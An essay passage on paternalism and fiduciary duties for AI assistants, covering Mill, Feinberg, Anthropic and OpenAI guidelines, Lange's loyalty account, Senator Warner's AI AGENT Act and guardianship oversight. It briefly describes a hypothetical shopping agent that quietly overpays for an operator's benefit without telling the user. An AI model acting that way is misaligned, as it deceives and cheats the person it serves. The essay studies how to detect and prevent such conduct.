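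The usual reply to Mill is that some choices are not really the person's own, and Mill accepted a version of it. If a man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). He would let the state stop people from harming themselves only when ignorance, pressure or confusion makes the choice substantially involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. The man on the telephone is much like the man on the bridge, because he wants to help his nephew and paying a stranger won't do that. Feinberg's second condition also supports a short hold on the bookkeeper's transfer, provided the service releases the money once it has found out whether the choice is voluntary.

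But people can stretch this reply too far. If the bookkeeper's choice can't be her own because nobody would freely choose an 80% chance of ruin, then everyone who chooses foolishly loses the right to choose, and Mill's principle protects only the choices that nobody objects to. So a service has to examine how she reached her decision without counting the decision itself against her. The size of the possible loss is a good reason to ask her more questions, but not to judge her answers more harshly.

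The gambler is a harder case, because on Saturday he may understand the odds as well as the bookkeeper does. But the service doesn't have to judge whether gambling is bad for him to briefly hold him to the instruction he gave on Monday.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies behind Claude and ChatGPT publish guidelines on how their models should treat users, and both aim for something between obeying users and acting in their best interests. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Anthropic's Claude models to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. In their example, a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug her way, much as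 the sensible adviser treats the bookkeeper.

OpenAI's guidelines put more emphasis on what the user intends. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that faithfulness does not mean literal obedience. For example, when a user asks for help comparing job offers, the model may assume that she still wants the predictable hours she once mentioned, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. "Human agency" covers people's ability to understand, choose and act. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* aimed to give users as much autonomy as was safe and feasible, and left many default instructions easy to override to avoid paternalism.

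Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. The job offers are a fair example. Showing people an assumption so they can correct it works well if they can tell it is wrong, but it doesn't help those who agree with whatever they last heard.

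Anthropic's guidelines have a similar gap. Askell and colleagues find a user's reliance on Claude acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. This is an informed-desire test, so it has the same problem as that theory with people who can't reflect. Claude should also treat users as relatively trusted adult members of the public unless the context suggests otherwise. That suits the bookkeeper, but the man on the telephone would get the same trust until something he wrote revealed his situation.

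Both companies also rank the user's instructions below their own rules and, generally, below the instructions of businesses that build products on their models, although Anthropic gives users some protections that those businesses can't remove. Models don't always follow the guidelines. In OpenAI's own tests against an earlier version of its guidelines, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time, up from 72% for the much older GPT-4o. A company can also rewrite its guidelines whenever it likes. A fiduciary duty would give users firmer protection, if technology companies can owe one.

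### Whether a technology company can be a fiduciary

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies holding large amounts of personal data should be *information fiduciaries*, with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the version that Balkin developed with Jonathan Zittrain. Platforms would have to act in people's best interests and keep their data secure. They could still make money from the data, but not by using it to abuse people's trust.

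Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. If a company earns more the longer people stay on its app, its shareholders' interests may conflict with those of its users, and its directors can't be loyal to both. Khan and Pozen also feared that calling such companies fiduciaries would make stronger measures, such as breaking them up, seem unnecessary.

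Balkin answered that directors must keep their company within the law. If a statute puts duties to users first, shareholders are entitled only to the profits the company can make while honouring those duties. This deals with the formal conflict between duties to users and duties to shareholders, but a company that profits from disloyalty will still be tempted to do as much of it as it can hide.

Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, makes a narrower claim in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. He applies fiduciary duties only to AI assistants that people use over a long period and come to rely on, not to digital platforms in general. He argues that developers owe these users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Care includes finding out about harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice. Good faith limits the purposes for which developers may change a system that people rely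 on, and candour requires them to tell users about conflicts and important changes.

On his account, a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if it harms nobody. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she profits from is in breach even if the business does well, because nobody can rely on her judgement in that position. A developer must eliminate a conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

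Lange distinguishes three kinds of measurement. Signals that track real benefit to users create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings measure that benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings are misleading but won't fix them because that would reduce engagement. Engagement tied to revenue creates a conflict from the start. Lange thinks this conflict is harder to neutralise than the one created by a financial adviser's commission, because the commission is separate from the advice, whereas an assistant trained to keep people engaged has the conflict built into its answers.

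This answers part of Khan and Pozen's objection by accepting it. If a business model can't be made compatible with loyalty, the business has to change. An AI service that charges the man a flat fee for paying his bills would be much easier to make loyal than one funded by advertising. But a flat fee doesn't remove every conflict, since the company still gains if he never leaves.

Loyalty also requires more than being helpful. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Mark Riedl and Deven Desai imagine a user who asks for an item at under $500. Her shopping agent finds it for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450, because the agent's operator has a deal with that seller. Her request has been met, and she may never learn that she overpaid by $25. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The same is true of a human agent who paid extra because the more expensive seller opposed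 animal cruelty, if that was the agent's cause and not the user's. The second example is awkward for AI developers, because they train their models to have values of their own.

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Jacob Erickson considers how a chatbot could be designed to be loyal. If its operator had taken money from payday lenders and a user asked about small-business loans, the chatbot would have to tell her about the money. If the conflict of interest were harmful enough, it might decline to answer. It would give information about gambling, but might suggest a helpline to someone who showed clear signs of a gambling problem. For preventing harm, Erickson suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it falls on anyone else. The bookkeeper's loss would be severe and likely, but it would fall on her alone, which is a reason to warn her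 rather than refuse.

Most of these remedies work by disclosing something to the user, which lets a capable person discount the advice or go elsewhere. The man on the telephone may not understand a notice about payday lenders, or may forget it before he finishes reading it. For him, a company has to remove the conflict of interest or give the notice to somebody who can act on it.

### The law in December 2026

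The European Union's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, imposes a narrow duty to serve people's best interests. It applies to companies that act as go-betweens for people who want to share their personal data. These companies must act in people's best interests when helping them exercise their rights over the data, in particular by explaining the intended uses, and advising on them where appropriate, before they consent. The duty probably wouldn't cover a bill-paying service or anyone who can't follow an explanation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the Act and move a lighter set of rules for these companies, with voluntary registration, into another law, the Data Act. This needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

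In the United States, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) comes closer to a general duty for AI agents. Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published it as a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced it in the Senate on 21 July as S. 5051. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the bill then went before the Senate's commerce committee. It is not law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

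The bill would give people a right to appoint a "custodial user agent", meaning software that acts for them on platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Under the June draft there are three sets of duties:

| Who owes the duty | To whom | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The software agent | The user | Don't benefit at her expense, cause foreseeable harm or go against her directions or reasonable expectations; act with ordinary prudence; keep records; don't use her data for advertising |
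| The company that provides the agent | The user, through the regulator | Take reasonable measures to make the agent comply, and answer for any pattern of violations |
| The large platform | The user and her agent | Let the agent in on fair terms |

Platforms that offer their own agents would have the same duties as anyone else. In Goodman's example, a shopper who used Amazon's assistant, Alexa, could expect it to act in her interests and not Amazon's.

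In *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the senator's office describes the bill as requiring agents to act in users' best interests. The draft's duties are mostly prohibitions, and they include no rule for when a user's directions conflict with avoiding foreseeable harm to her. This could be a problem for the bookkeeper, if her pension provider were large enough for the bill to cover. No contract or consent can waive the duties, so if buying the mining shares counts as foreseeable harm, her agent may not buy them however clearly she tells it to. If it does nothing, it arguably breaks no rule. A court might instead hold that a risky investment is not a harm, because it may succeed. The ban on waivers is rightly meant to stop companies from removing the duties in their terms of service, but it could also stop an agent from carrying out a capable person's decisions.

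Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than she expected, the dispute over the charge could involve her, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider.

The draft suits users who can manage an agent. They must expressly authorise it, be able to revoke that authority, and be able to see its records on request. Users, platforms and agents may complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, but the draft does not list relatives. The man on the telephone may be unable to do any of these things. His daughter could perhaps do them in his name under her power of attorney, if the FTC accepted her.

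### When the principal cannot complain

A capable client polices her agent without much thought. If money goes missing, she notices, complains, and takes her business elsewhere. Riedl and Desai rely partly on this when they note that a bank can often reverse a purchase if the customer believes her agent exceeded its authority. A client in a coma cannot report such a purchase to her bank.

Heavier penalties can't easily make up for this. Suppose a dishonest operator gains *G* by cheating a customer. With probability *d* somebody finds out, and the operator then has to repay *G* and pay a fine *F*. On average, cheating pays if

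(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *F*.

So to deter it, the fine must be at least (1 − *d*)/*d* times the gain.

| Chance that somebody finds out | Fine needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

If the man were the only person who could catch the operator, *d* would be close to zero and no realistic fine would be large enough. Raising the chance of discovery from 1% to 20% has the same effect as multiplying the fine by about 25. So for principals without capacity, most of the effort has to go into making sure that someone else is monitoring the operator.

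Guardianship courts have long had to do this. An American guardian who manages someone's money usually has to list the property at the start, file regular accounts, and ask the court before doing anything that would benefit herself. Many courts also make her post a bond, so there is money to replace anything she takes. In England and Wales, the Office of the Public Guardian supervises deputies in a similar way.

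There is more evidence about how these safeguards fail than about how often they work. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Courts had failed to screen the guardian properly in six cases and to oversee the guardian afterwards in twelve. GAO's investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states under invented identities, one of which used a dead person's social security number, and succeeded in all four. GAO picked the 20 cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common abuse is. In 2016 it reported that nobody knew, partly because courts couldn't reliably count their guardianships. The Office of the Public Guardian's count of reported concerns doesn't show how common abuse is in England and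 Wales either.

Requiring accounts, then, achieves little if no one reads them. An AI service can easily keep accounts, because software can log everything it does. But an ordinary account would show only that the shopping agent paid $450. To catch the disloyalty, a reviewer would also need to see the $425 offer the agent passed over and the instructions its operator had given it. Lange asks for something like this, an audit trail that records the basis of each decision affecting users.

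No court could read millions of such records, but it could sample them. Reviewers can also test software in ways they can't test a human guardian. They could run the service on a thousand pairs of invented customers, identical except that in each pair one customer owes money to a company the operator owns, and see whether the service pays that bill sooner. They would have to repeat the test after every update. Goodman warns that keeping agents faithful, and verifying that they have stayed so, is a very hard technical problem. A test of this kind also finds only the favouritism that someone thought to look for. The reviewers must also be independent. Lange wants them to have no commercial tie to the developer, and to have access to its training data and monitoring systems and the authority to publish what they find.

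Limits on gifts and self-dealing probably transfer best. A service could refuse to pay its own operator, or any company with a stake in it, until an outsider approves the payment, and it could cap what it sends to people the man has never paid before. Neither rule requires the service to work out what he wants. A low cap might also block his December gift, but his daughter could quickly approve it.

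Somebody other than the principal also needs the power to dismiss the service. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* treats the software and the organisation that runs it as a single system, because only the organisation can take on legal obligations. The daughter can then complain to the organisation, sue it or replace it. If she is the one taking the money, or if he has no family, an independent visitor would need the same powers. Whoever dismisses the service should also be able to transfer his records to the next one, or he will lose much of the evidence of what he cared about when he was well.

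The last safeguard is the person's right to ask the court to end the guardianship and restore her rights, but she has to know that she can. The singer Britney Spears spent more than 13 years under a conservatorship, California's name for an adult guardianship. During that time she recorded albums and performed for long runs in Las Vegas. In 2021 she told the court that she hadn't known she could ask to end it. She had money, fans who campaigned for her and no difficulty speaking for herself. A retired teacher in a nursing home without those advantages would presumably find it harder to end a guardianship.

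With an AI service, the burden of proof can instead fall on whoever wants a restriction to continue. Suppose an infection leaves an old woman confused for two weeks, and her service starts holding her payments for her son's approval. If the hold lasts until she objects, she may never get her authority back, especially if her son likes the arrangement or the operator charges extra for it. The hold should expire after a few weeks, and the service should go back to following her instructions unless someone independent finds that she still can't give them.
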